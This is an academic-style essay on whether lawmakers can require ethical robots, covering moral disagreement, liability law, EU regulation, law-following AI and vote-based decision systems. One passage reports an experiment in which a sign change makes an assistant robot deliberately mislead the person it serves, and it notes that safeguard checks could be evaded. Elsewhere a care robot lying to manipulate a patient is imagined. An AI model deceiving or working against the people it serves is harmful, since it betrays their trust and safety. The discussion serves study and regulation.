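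Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that every existing way of defining moral terms for a machine fails. If programmers fix a strict meaning, the machine will do things that most people find wrong. For example, a robot that may never use physical force on a peaceful person could not drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve this, because people also disagree about which exceptions to add. If the machine may choose among meanings, it can rationalise, like a man who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he killed nobody. If it learns meanings from human behaviour, it will also learn human failings.

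Arvan thinks agreeing on a principle wouldn't help much, because ethicists disagree about what each principle means. Kant said that we must never treat people merely as means. Some philosophers take this to require people's actual consent, others only that they could consent, and others that they would rationally agree from an impartial standpoint. A patient with dementia who spits out her tablet has not consented to taking it, but she might have agreed if she had been able to think it over.

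Arvan's examples are a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to get every case right, but legislators can accept some mistakes. A speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving in fog, and we keep it because having no limit would be worse. A rule against force with an exception for rescues would also produce some bad results, but a legislature could reasonably prefer it to no rule. Arvan himself is hopeful about machines, which he thinks could learn to interpret moral words better than we do by simulating possible pasts and futures and renegotiating meanings with people.

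### How exactly lawmakers must state a duty

Lawmakers must say what a duty requires, but only loosely. Drivers in many countries must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute lists everything this involves, so courts work it out case by case. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, thinks it is impossible to write laws that match our moral principles unless judges supply a large amount of unstated common sense. Lawmakers could therefore write a loose standard for courts to fill in, a familiar option that sceptics omit when they present a choice between an empty text and an imposed morality.

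Sceptics can reply that a robot has to act before any court rules. Charisi and colleagues go further and say that an algorithm must specify every scenario in which it could face an ethical decision. This is too strong, because a program can have a default, such as calling a nurse, for situations its designers didn't foresee. More importantly, the duty binds the maker, not the robot. A company has lawyers and engineers who can interpret "reasonable care", choose a behaviour and prepare to defend it. The standard would still rule out some behaviour, such as a robot threatening to withhold breakfast, which no maker could defend.

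But a loose standard has drawbacks. Until a court rules, the company chooses the values, and it may be tempted to favour a son who pays for the robot over the mother who lives with it. A robot that misjudges a patient's refusal can also repeat the mistake every morning in 50,000 homes, while a nurse's misjudgement affects one patient. Makers also deserve some warning of what the law forbids, especially if they could face criminal penalties. American courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for people to know what they prohibit.

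Language models have made the contrast between prescriptions and algorithms less sharp than it was in 2017. A maker can now tell a model in plain English not to harm the user, but the model's training determines how it interprets "harm". Charisi and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that choosing which features of the data a learning system attends to is already, to some extent, choosing a moral theory. If a maker rewards a care robot for keeping patients out of hospital, it will probably learn to nag them, whereas rewarding it for following their stated wishes will teach it to leave them alone. In either case, the maker has chosen among values without writing the choice down.

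Brundage is right that machine ethics offers no guarantee, but this weakens the case for a legal duty less than it may seem to. Surgeons can't guarantee that their patients will survive, and the law holds them to a standard of competence instead.

### Whether there must be a right answer

A more radical sceptic might say that moral disagreement runs deep because there is no moral truth, so lawmakers who demand ethical behaviour want something that doesn't exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a well-known version of the first part of this argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought the best explanation for why moral codes differ among societies was that people's convictions reflect their ways of life. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than because they have perceived a fact about marriage.

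Disagreement alone doesn't establish this. Geologists once disagreed by billions of years about the age of the Earth, but there was still a fact about how old it was. Some moral disagreements also come from factual mistakes. If the son believes that one missed tablet will probably kill his mother, a conversation with her doctor might end the quarrel. Mackie accepted that scientists can disagree about a real fact, but thought moral disagreement has a different explanation. Philosophers still argue about whether he was right.

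The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that the existence of moral facts makes little difference to people who have to make law together. Even if there is a fact about whether the robot should tell the son, legislators have no agreed method for finding it, and each side will believe it supports them. Legislators also do not need a moral fact for every line they draw. Few people believe that adulthood really begins on an eighteenth birthday, but a voting law has to name some age.

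LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, suggest that AI researchers talk about values instead of ethics. They argue that values always belong to someone, so researchers who use the word have to say whose values they mean. It would be good for lawmakers to do the same, whatever they think about moral truth. A bill requiring "ethical" robots sounds neutral, but if it said whether robots must follow the values of the patient, the family or the medical profession, its opponents would know exactly what to oppose.

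### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People with incompatible values may still support the same rule. John Rawls built much of his later political philosophy on this possibility. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free societies will always contain reasonable people with conflicting religious and moral outlooks, but that these people can reach an "overlapping consensus" on basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. This differs from a truce because each group would keep supporting the principles even if it became strong enough to impose its own views.

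People with different moral views could support a rule that a robot must never secretly medicate a competent adult. A Kantian could support it because deception bypasses the patient's reason. A utilitarian could support it because patients who suspect their food is drugged will stop trusting their carers, and perhaps stop eating. A Catholic could support it out of respect for human dignity. If all three sincerely endorse the rule, the legislature has set a definite requirement without imposing one group's morality on the others. This kind of agreement is broader than the Andersons' consensus condition, which depends only on what ethicists think.

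However, Rawls intended overlapping consensus for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and didn't expect it to settle the details of ordinary legislation. The overlap tends to shrink as instructions become more specific. The Kantian, the utilitarian and the Catholic agree about the porridge but may disagree about whether the robot should message the nurse when the woman openly refuses her tablet. Citizens who share a principle can leave that question until it comes up, but a maker has to program some response before the robot goes on sale.

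Some AI researchers have hoped to find more agreement in what people would want if they were better informed than in their present opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that there may be several valid ways to extrapolate and no objective grounds for choosing one. An inspector also couldn't check a robot's behavior against these wishes, because the people who would hold them are hypothetical.

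Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, starts from particular cases instead of shared principles. In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), he observed that people often agree on a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it. Two people can vote for the same law protecting an endangered species, one because they value the species for its own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine. Judges on a panel constantly agree on who wins without agreeing on the deeper reasons.

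People with different values may still agree on particular cases, which challenges the premise that nobody can say what ethical behaviour requires without choosing among values. A panel of nurses, patients and priests could agree that a care robot must call an ambulance when the woman it looks after collapses and must not show her neighbours footage from her bathroom. The panel could publish a hundred such rulings without appealing to a moral theory.

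But judges rule on one dispute at a time, after the facts are known, and can wait for the next dispute before deciding how far a ruling extends. A robot will meet a situation outside the hundred cases on its first day, and it has to work out which ruling is most similar. GenEth does this with scored features, but somebody has to choose the features. People with different theories would choose different ones, so the theoretical dispute that the panel avoided would arise again when deciding which cases are similar.

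Sunstein also described the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase but disagree about what it covers. Such agreements are common in constitutions and tempting for anyone writing rules for robots. According to Charisi and colleagues, BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, identifies the issues that call for an ethical decision but doesn't prescribe the decisions. That can be a sensible place to start, but a maker who followed the standard would still have to decide about the tablet.

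### Making law without agreement

Waldron's answer to the sceptics is more sweeping because he doesn't look for hidden agreement. *Law and Disagreement* (1999) describes what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action on some matter but disagree about what it should be. If they all agreed, they would have much less need for a legislature. So disagreement about how robots should behave is a reason to legislate, provided that people need a common rule.

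One objection to this case is that imposing a morality can be legitimate. Every law on abortion, inheritance or animal slaughter requires some people to live under a rule they think is wrong. Waldron argues that this is acceptable because the legislature heard each side and decided by a vote in which everyone counted equally. If parliament sides with the mother, the son can campaign to reverse the decision, but he can't reasonably complain that parliament needed his agreement. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that schemes requiring absolute consensus don't work in large groups, because anyone who stands to lose can block them.

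On this view, Yampolskiy and Fox ask too much in wanting a code that would satisfy humanity as a whole, since no tax law has ever done that. Someone can also take moral disagreement seriously and still want regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that aligning machines with human values will be hard "given that we cannot solve it even among ourselves", but argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI.

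Jeffrey Johnston's *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) also treats law as a continuing activity. It defines law as both rules and the processes for enacting, managing, enforcing and litigating them, and concludes that effective legal systems are the best way to make AI safe. A legislature that gets the tablet rule wrong can amend it, and makers could update every robot overnight, much faster than anyone could retrain every nurse.

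Waldron shows that a legislature is entitled to choose, but not that it will choose clearly enough for a machine. Politicians often pass a bill by agreeing on words that each party can interpret in its own way. Human officials then work out what the words mean, and citizens and courts can challenge their interpretation. When a robot maker has to interpret the words, an unelected programmer may decide what they mean, in code that the public never sees. The vote then gives democratic authority to a phrase like "respect the patient", but not to the robot's decision to message her son.

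People also make laws less strict in practice. A police officer may ignore a trivial offence, and a nurse may quietly break a rule she finds cruel. A robot that applies the majority's rule every time removes that leniency for those who opposed the rule. The mother might tolerate a law requiring carers to report missed tablets as long as her carer sometimes forgot. Legislators should therefore expect a rule to be harsher when it governs machines than when it governs people, and may want to write in the leniency that they normally leave to human discretion.

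### Acting while unsure which theory is right

An official may herself be unsure which moral theory is correct. Some philosophers think she should treat this like uncertainty about facts. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The official assigns each theory a probability of being correct and scores each action according to each theory. She then multiplies each score by the theory's probability, adds up the results for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

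Suppose she is 60% confident in a view that puts the patient's autonomy first and 40% confident in one that puts her health first. She might score the robot's responses to a refused tablet like this:

| Response | Autonomy view (60%) | Health view (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ask again in an hour | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Tell the nurse | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

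Asking again has the highest total, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6, because it is tolerable on both views, though it comes first on neither. If the official had followed only the theory she found more probable, the robot would have accepted the refusal. The method also produces a definite instruction in advance, which a maker needs and which Rawls, Sunstein and Waldron do not provide.

The main objection is that the theories may share no common scale. Both columns run from 0 to 10 only because the official wrote them that way. If one point on the health scale is worth *k* points on the autonomy scale, the totals become 6 for accepting the refusal, 4.2 + 2.4*k* for asking again and 4*k* for telling the nurse. The robot should then accept the refusal if *k* is below 0.75, ask again if *k* is between 0.75 and about 2.6, and tell the nurse if *k* is higher. The official's confidence in each theory and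 each theory's ranking of the responses are the same in all three cases.

Neither theory gives a value for *k*. Someone who holds the health view might count years of healthy life, while someone who holds the autonomy view considers how far an action overrides a person's will. It isn't obvious what would make one of these quantities larger than the other.

The official could decide that each theory's worst option always gets 0 and its best always gets 10, as in the table. But then the answer depends on which options she lists. Suppose she adds forcing the tablet into the woman's mouth. This scores 10 on the health view, because the woman gets her drug, but −30 on the autonomy view, which treats it as far worse than telling the nurse. Rescaling the autonomy scores to run from 0 to 10 gives 10 for accepting the refusal, 9.25 for asking again, 7.5 for telling the nurse and 0 for force. The new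 totals are 6.0, 7.95, 8.5 and 4.0. The robot now tells the nurse, only because the official listed an option that she would never choose.

When moral theories share no scale, MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to adjust each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out, but somebody still has to decide which options to count. Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem. If a theory forbids deception whatever the consequences, the natural score for deceiving someone is minus infinity, and then even 1% confidence in that theory rules out every lie.

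Someone also has to choose the percentages. Charisi and colleagues mention the puzzle "Cake or Death", in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. Any person can answer this, but a machine without common sense has only the probabilities its programmers gave it. On contested questions, the programmers have no obvious answer to give it. A regulator who wrote 60% and 40% into a standard would have to justify those figures to a son who is certain that his mother's health comes first.

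## The case for holding makers to existing law instead of morality

Some writers think regulators should not have to set percentages for choosing between ethical theories, because robots need not follow any. They would impose legal duties on the company that makes the robot, as the law already does with companies that make cars and ovens, and place no moral requirements on the robot itself.

### Whether anyone needs a moral machine

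Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the most direct attack on moral machines in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They object to robots that reason about moral questions without human input at the time, which are roughly Moor's explicit ethical agents. They reject every reason machine ethicists have given for building them. They want a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim they can reason ethically until someone offers better reasons, but they would let academics continue their research.

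Machine ethicists often say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals and care homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, looks for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing, but the human operator decides what to do. The Andersons answer, in Poulsen and colleagues, that they would also leave disputed decisions to people, but that machines acting on their own will inevitably need ethics. Fabio Fossa adds that Corti has no moral role only because an operator is present. Without operators, the software would make their decisions. The woman with the heart tablet lives alone, so nobody is there to decide what her robot should do when she refuses.

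Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that robots need moral reasoning to avoid hurting people. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers, or by limiting where people use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent injury, makers should call the result a safe robot, since the word "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. Fossa agrees with the Andersons that preventing harm is not enough, and gives the example of a care robot that goes on feeding a weak but clear-headed patient after she decides to stop eating. The robot is safe in the sense that it never hurts her physically, but it is still doing something terrible.

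A lawyer could explain what is wrong here without appealing to machine ethics. In England and many other countries, a competent adult may refuse food and treatment even if she will die, and anyone who forces them on her breaks the law. So safety is too narrow a standard, but the maker may need to know the law better rather than adopt a moral theory.

Machine ethicists also argue that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where people use such machines. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its moves in the board game Go, but this was harmless because the program could only place stones on a board. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to recommend moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because people will trust them. The Andersons think a principle people can inspect resolves this inconsistency.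 Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also contributed to the 2019 replies, doubts that ethical behaviour would earn trust. He thinks an elderly person would come to trust a robot that could answer questions such as "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" and then did what it had said. A maker could build that ability into a robot with no ethical principles.

Some people want robots that refuse immoral orders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should bring an elderly man his fourth glass of wine, and say that anyone who wants the robot to decide must first explain how to tell a good robot from a bad one. The Andersons treat this as an ordinary conflict between autonomy and harm. They say that if the man's doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine. Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for.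 A man who accepted a robot to look after his health has agreed to some interference, while a robot he bought just to help with physical tasks should bring the glass. Her answer suits lawmakers because a sales contract can record what the buyer agreed to. But she admits that patients may also withdraw from treatment, so his earlier agreement doesn't settle what he may drink later.

The remaining reasons are that machines could reason about morality better than people do, and that building them would teach us about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that there is no agreed standard for "better", and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The Andersons think machines have an advantage because evolution made humans favour themselves and their own group, and that well-behaved robots could even serve as role models. On learning about ethics,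 the critics say that people don't reason by applying ethical theories, so programming a theory reveals little about human morality. The Andersons expect to discover principles that ethicists use but have not stated. Either way, the prospect of learning about ethics is a reason to do research, which the moratorium would allow.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show that a robot can be useful in a hospital without moral reasoning. Their proposed moratorium on robots whose makers claim ethical reasoning skills is harder to defend. Winfield is sceptical about using explicitly ethical machines, but he called the proposal premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Companies now sell language models that will discuss moral choices, so a moratorium would have products to stop. But it would be easy to evade, because a maker could drop the claim and sell the same machine.

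### Rules for people instead of robots

If the robot has no moral duties, someone else must have them. In September 2010, two British research councils, which fund engineering and the humanities, held a retreat for roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists. The participants wrote five rules, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published formally. In short:

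1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Makers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine.
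5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Like the European Parliament later, the group wanted rules for people instead of Asimov's rules for robots. The five rules are meant to inform debate and have no legal force, though the British standard BS 8611 incorporates them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped write them, explains the thinking behind them in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). The funders feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics added the points that robots are not responsible parties and that makers should not deceive users about what robots can do. Bryson concludes that making a robot carries the same responsibilities as making any other product sold in Britain, so existing law should be adequate.

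Holding makers to existing law works well for the tablet in the porridge. Boden and colleagues mention refusing treatment as part of a person's right to control her own life, and English law already protects that right. Someone who slips a drug into a competent adult's food without her consent commits a battery, so a maker that designs a robot to do this is designing it to break the law. No panel of ethicists is needed to decide the case, and the son can't complain that the maker imposed its own morality on him.

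But the authors went beyond existing law when they deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self defence" into a robot, such as a taser against thieves, and they acknowledged this. They found the rule against deception the hardest to word. Bryson reports that some roboticists reject it because they think a robot must deceive lonely people to comfort them. She replies that people become attached to fictional characters without being deceived, and that experiments could show whether robots are different. If deception did turn out to be necessary, she would weigh its harms against its benefits, which is a moral judgement that existing law does not settle.

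### Who takes the blame

Bryson worries mainly that people will excuse themselves by blaming the machine. In an interview with Weng (2016), *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, she called giving AI ethical status a moral hazard because it lets manufacturers and operators escape their responsibilities. Soldiers, commanders and governments already find it hard to divide the blame for a death in war. If they could also blame the weapon, she argues, it would become a "sink" for guilt that belongs to them. She calls a robot well designed only if its maker will take full responsibility for its actions and governments will license it as safe.

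Companies do try to avoid liability by blaming their machines. In 2024, Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice about refunds that its website's chatbot had given a bereaved passenger. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay.

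The tribunal could do so because the chatbot had no legal standing of its own. The European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" might have made the case harder. A group of governments once set up the International Tin Council to support the price of tin, and gave it legal personality. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the governments, but the English courts held that the debts were the council's alone. A company could similarly avoid liability by using a robot with legal personality and an empty bank account. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that some scholars think limited legal standing for AI could make it easier to assign liability, but it also reports the fear that such standing would shield the humans involved.

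The Andersons also want designers and builders to take the blame, because they think ethical machines would lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. Bryson does not object to software that recognises and reasons about ethical consequences, as long as nobody holds the software responsible. A legislature could therefore require a care robot to reason about a refusal and still hold its maker liable for the result. The danger Bryson describes comes from shifting liability away from the maker, and lawmakers can refuse to do that however the machine reasons.

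### One line of code

Even with good principles and a responsible maker, a robot may not stay ethical. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easily a programmer could turn a helpful robot against the person it serves. They put two Nao robots in an arena with two spots that served as buttons. One robot stood in for a woman who had to choose a button without knowing which was correct, and the other, her assistant, had that information. Reaching the correct button counted as a reward and reaching the wrong one as a penalty.

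About once a second, the assistant considered five actions. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score, *q*, that depended on its distance *d* in metres from the wrong button:

> q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and a robot one metre away from it gets almost 1. The assistant then chose the action with the highest overall value, provided that the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. One line of code determined that overall value, and the experimenters tried three versions of it:

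| Overall value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| The woman's score | Pointed her to the correct button if she was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone |
| Its own score | Walked to the correct button itself, whatever she was doing |
| The woman's score with a minus sign | Pointed her to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and otherwise left her alone |

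With the minus sign, the wrong button is worth −0.08 and the correct one nearly −1, so the assistant prefers whatever makes her lose. The rest of the program, including how it predicts where she is going and how she will respond to advice, is the same in all three versions.

These were small demonstrations, and the "woman" was a robot programmed to follow any advice, so we can't use them to estimate how often real people would be misled. They do show how little a programmer has to change to make the assistant harmful, but not that a robot without ethical rules would be safer. The harmful version works because the assistant can predict what the woman wants and how she will react, and a merely "safe" care robot with the same abilities would be as easy to misuse.

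Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the rules failed the check. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineers alone cannot prevent the misuse of robots, and that preventing it will take regulation backed by legislation. A duty to build ethical machines would be only part of that regulation, because someone other than the maker may alter a robot's rules to make it behave unethically.

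### What an injured person must prove

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, is its main law on compensation for defective products that makers place on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under both, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

The new directive addresses much of the European Parliament's worry about robots that learn. Software now counts as a product. A court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect arose from software or updates the maker still controls.

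Claimants also get help proving their case. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker does not. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or malfunctioned in an obvious way. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

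The directive covers part of what worried Vanderelst and Winfield. Anyone who substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and then sells it takes on a manufacturer's liability. If a hacker exploits a security defect in a robot, the maker can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker. Criminal law deals with a hacker who changes a robot in someone's home without selling it.

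If the woman has a stroke after the robot accepts her refusal, a court applying the directive must still decide whether accepting it was a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Her family could argue that the medication robot was meant to prevent strokes and failed, which the court must consider when a product's purpose is to prevent damage. The maker could answer that no competent adult is entitled to expect a machine to override her. At least the judge would give reasons for choosing between these arguments, in a public ruling that other makers could read.

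The directive's definition of damage also leaves out being deceived or humiliated. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, and damage to property and personal data files. If the woman finds the tablet in her porridge and is furious, she has no claim under the directive, though she may have one if she becomes so afraid of her food that a psychiatrist diagnoses a disorder. She could still sue for battery under national law, because the directive does not affect claims on other grounds.

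Under the directive, a maker is also not liable if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Suppose a statute ordered robots to accept every refusal by a patient, and a patient died after her robot did so. The maker could cite the statute as a defence, and her family might recover nothing under the directive. Lawmakers who prescribe exactly how a robot must behave may therefore shift the losses caused by their own mistakes from makers to victims.

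### What a maker must do before sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machine design. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, a post by the product-testing company Intertek. It doesn't cover weapons or most road vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to Arkin's military robots or to driverless cars. It also excludes many household appliances, so the maker of a home care robot would first have to find out whether the robot counts as an excluded appliance.

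Makers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside assessor for certain risky categories. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, these include machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can change. An example would be a learning camera system that stops a robot's arm when someone's hand is in the way. The regulation also requires makers to keep self-learning machines within a defined task and space and to let people correct them at any time. Where relevant, such a machine must respond appropriately to people and tell its operators what it will do and why.

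That last requirement comes close to regulating manners, and it resembles Winfield's idea of a robot that can explain itself. But it concerns communication, so a robot could satisfy it by clearly announcing that it was about to report a missed tablet to the son, whether or not it should report her.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so that the main technical rules for AI with a safety function in a machine will come from the Machinery Regulation instead. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now write the new rules, which have to cover risk management, data, documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026). These are mostly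 process requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does the job of mechanical guards, and workers may die if it fails.

Even physical safety, on which nearly everyone agrees, takes committees years to turn into requirements an inspector can check. Legged robots need their own safety standards because cutting the power, which makes most industrial robots safe, makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto someone. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to keep their balance.

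### Robots that obey the law

These laws bind makers and leave the machine to follow its program. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, instead proposes that AI agents consult the law themselves. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. They should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law, and should refuse an illegal order much as an honest accountant refuses to falsify the books. The paper warns against an "AI henchman", which would break the law for its employer whenever it could get away with it.

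O'Keefe and his co-authors rely on language models' ability to read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, rather than on a "legal machine language". They would start where the stakes are highest, such as in government, and with the most important rules, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

The proposal offers a way around moral disagreement. An AI company that picks a moral theory for its agent imposes that choice on millions of users who had no say in it. If it trains the agent to obey the law instead, it defers to rules that citizens settled through elections, legislatures and courts, and can change the same way. Waldron's argument about voting also applies here.

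The law settles much of the quarrel over the tablet. A law-following care robot would not hide the drug in the woman's food, because that is battery. In the European Union, its maker could generally share her health data with her son only if she explicitly agreed or another listed exception applied, so the robot would not tell him about her refusal. The son may think this is wrong, but legislators have already considered such conflicts between patients and their families and decided most of them in the patient's favour.

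O'Keefe and his co-authors would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which contradicts the British principle that a robot is never legally responsible. They compare this with the invention of the corporation as a legal person, though an agent could have duties without having a person's rights. Bryson's objection still applies to some extent, because the threat of prison can't deter a robot. But lawmakers could get most of the benefit by instead requiring the maker to build an agent that refuses to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it. The agent would still need to reason about the law, so it would be a narrower kind of explicit ethical agent, one that applies statutes and court rulings instead of moral principles.

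### Where obeying the law is not enough

Much wrongdoing is legal. The law prohibits fraud, perjury and defamation, but not most other lies. A care robot could falsely tell a patient that her granddaughter will cry if she skips her pill, or that the nurse is disappointed in her. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour, but only where this is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would probably allow a small lie that gets a patient to take a useful drug.

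Legislators have good reasons to leave most lies alone. Investigating every false compliment would intrude on people's private lives, and people who lie a lot lose their friends. These reasons are weaker for robots. An inspector can test a model of robot before sale without that intrusion, and the woman can't easily replace a robot that her son has paid for. So there is a case for holding robots to a stricter standard of honesty than the law sets for people. But that would be a new duty, which lawmakers would have to defend on moral grounds.

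A machine may also follow a rule even where the law allows an exception. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the story to argue against machines that make moral judgements, but it is at least as strong an objection to machines that apply a legal rule. Many legal systems would excuse her for driving away, because they recognise a defence for people who break the law to escape serious danger. A device that checks only the alcohol limit doesn't allow for that defence. An agent that could read the whole law might allow for it, but would then have to judge how dangerous her partner was.

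Laws also conflict across borders. A doctor in the Netherlands may help a patient die under certain conditions, but would commit a crime by doing the same in many other countries. A maker can load local rules into each robot, much as carmakers put the steering wheel on the correct side for each country. This is harder for software that works in several countries at once. An American court can order a company to hand over messages it stores in Europe, while European privacy law may forbid the company to comply. If it does, an agent told only to obey the law would have no lawful option, and someone would have to tell it which law to break.

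Some laws are unjust. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, Americans who hid people escaping from slavery could go to prison, and we now admire those who did it anyway. Dozens of countries still criminalise sex between men. A law-following robot in one of them would refuse to help with whatever the statute forbids, and its owner could not change that with moral arguments. Limiting the proposal to core criminal and constitutional law helps in countries with decent constitutions, but elsewhere the unjust rules may be in the criminal code. Distinguishing between obeying a law and enforcing it would also help, since a maker could train a robot not to commit crimes without training it to report its owner's. Even so, Waldron's argument supports obedience only where people have a real vote, so a maker that relied on it would need to judge which governments deserve obedience, which is the kind of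 moral judgement that following the law was supposed to avoid.

Liability applies only after an injury, but makers who expect to pay damages will often take care beforehand, and the Machinery Regulation and law-following designs both apply earlier. However, all three work best against serious harms that the law already covers. A robot that asks its patient eleven times every morning whether she is sure about the tablet may be making her life miserable, but she has no injury to sue over, and the robot is probably not breaking any law.

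## The case for settling the values by vote or by user choice

Existing law leaves the maker to decide how often a care robot may ask about a refused tablet. Some researchers would take such decisions away from makers without waiting for moral agreement. One proposal, aggregation, is to combine many people's judgements into one decision by a fixed rule and build that decision into every machine. Another is to let each user choose a setting for her own machine. Researchers have developed both ideas mainly for driverless cars in unavoidable-harm cases, where anything the car does will harm someone or something.

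### Turning votes into a program

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working system for making ethical decisions by vote. They accept that nobody can specify the correct ethical principles, and propose using society's preferences instead. A car has no time to poll the public before a crash, so the system does most of its processing in advance.

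It begins by asking people which of two possible outcomes of a crash they would prefer. The researchers used 18,254,285 such comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Twenty-two features describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 types of character, including pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

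The system then learns a model of each voter. It gives every feature a weight, and scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. It picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable, according to this formula:

> Probability of choosing outcome x over outcome z = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as x's score rises above the other. Suppose a car must hit either two adults or one child. If Ruth's weights are −1 for each adult killed and −1.5 for each child, hitting the adults scores −2 and hitting the child scores −1.5. Under the model, she has a 69% chance of choosing to hit the child.

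The next step is to average all the voters' weights. If the only other voter is Omar, whose weights are −1 for an adult and −3 for a child, the averages are −1 and −2.25. On the road, the car uses these averages to score its options and chooses the one with the highest score. Hitting the two adults scores −2 and hitting the child scores −2.25, so it hits the adults.

Ruth and Omar disagreed, and the average favored Omar because his weights differed more. In this model, larger weights mean more predictable choices, so a person who always answers the same way can move the average more than someone who wavers, even though the second person may have thought harder.

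Voting rules often pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this hardly matters once the system has a single set of average weights, because the option with the highest score is then a winner under all the common rules. The summary treats the public as random variation around one set of scores, with the same spread for every option, so of any two options, the one with the higher score comes out ahead more often. But the averaging has already dealt with the disagreement between Ruth and Omar by then, and the theorem doesn't show that it did so fairly.

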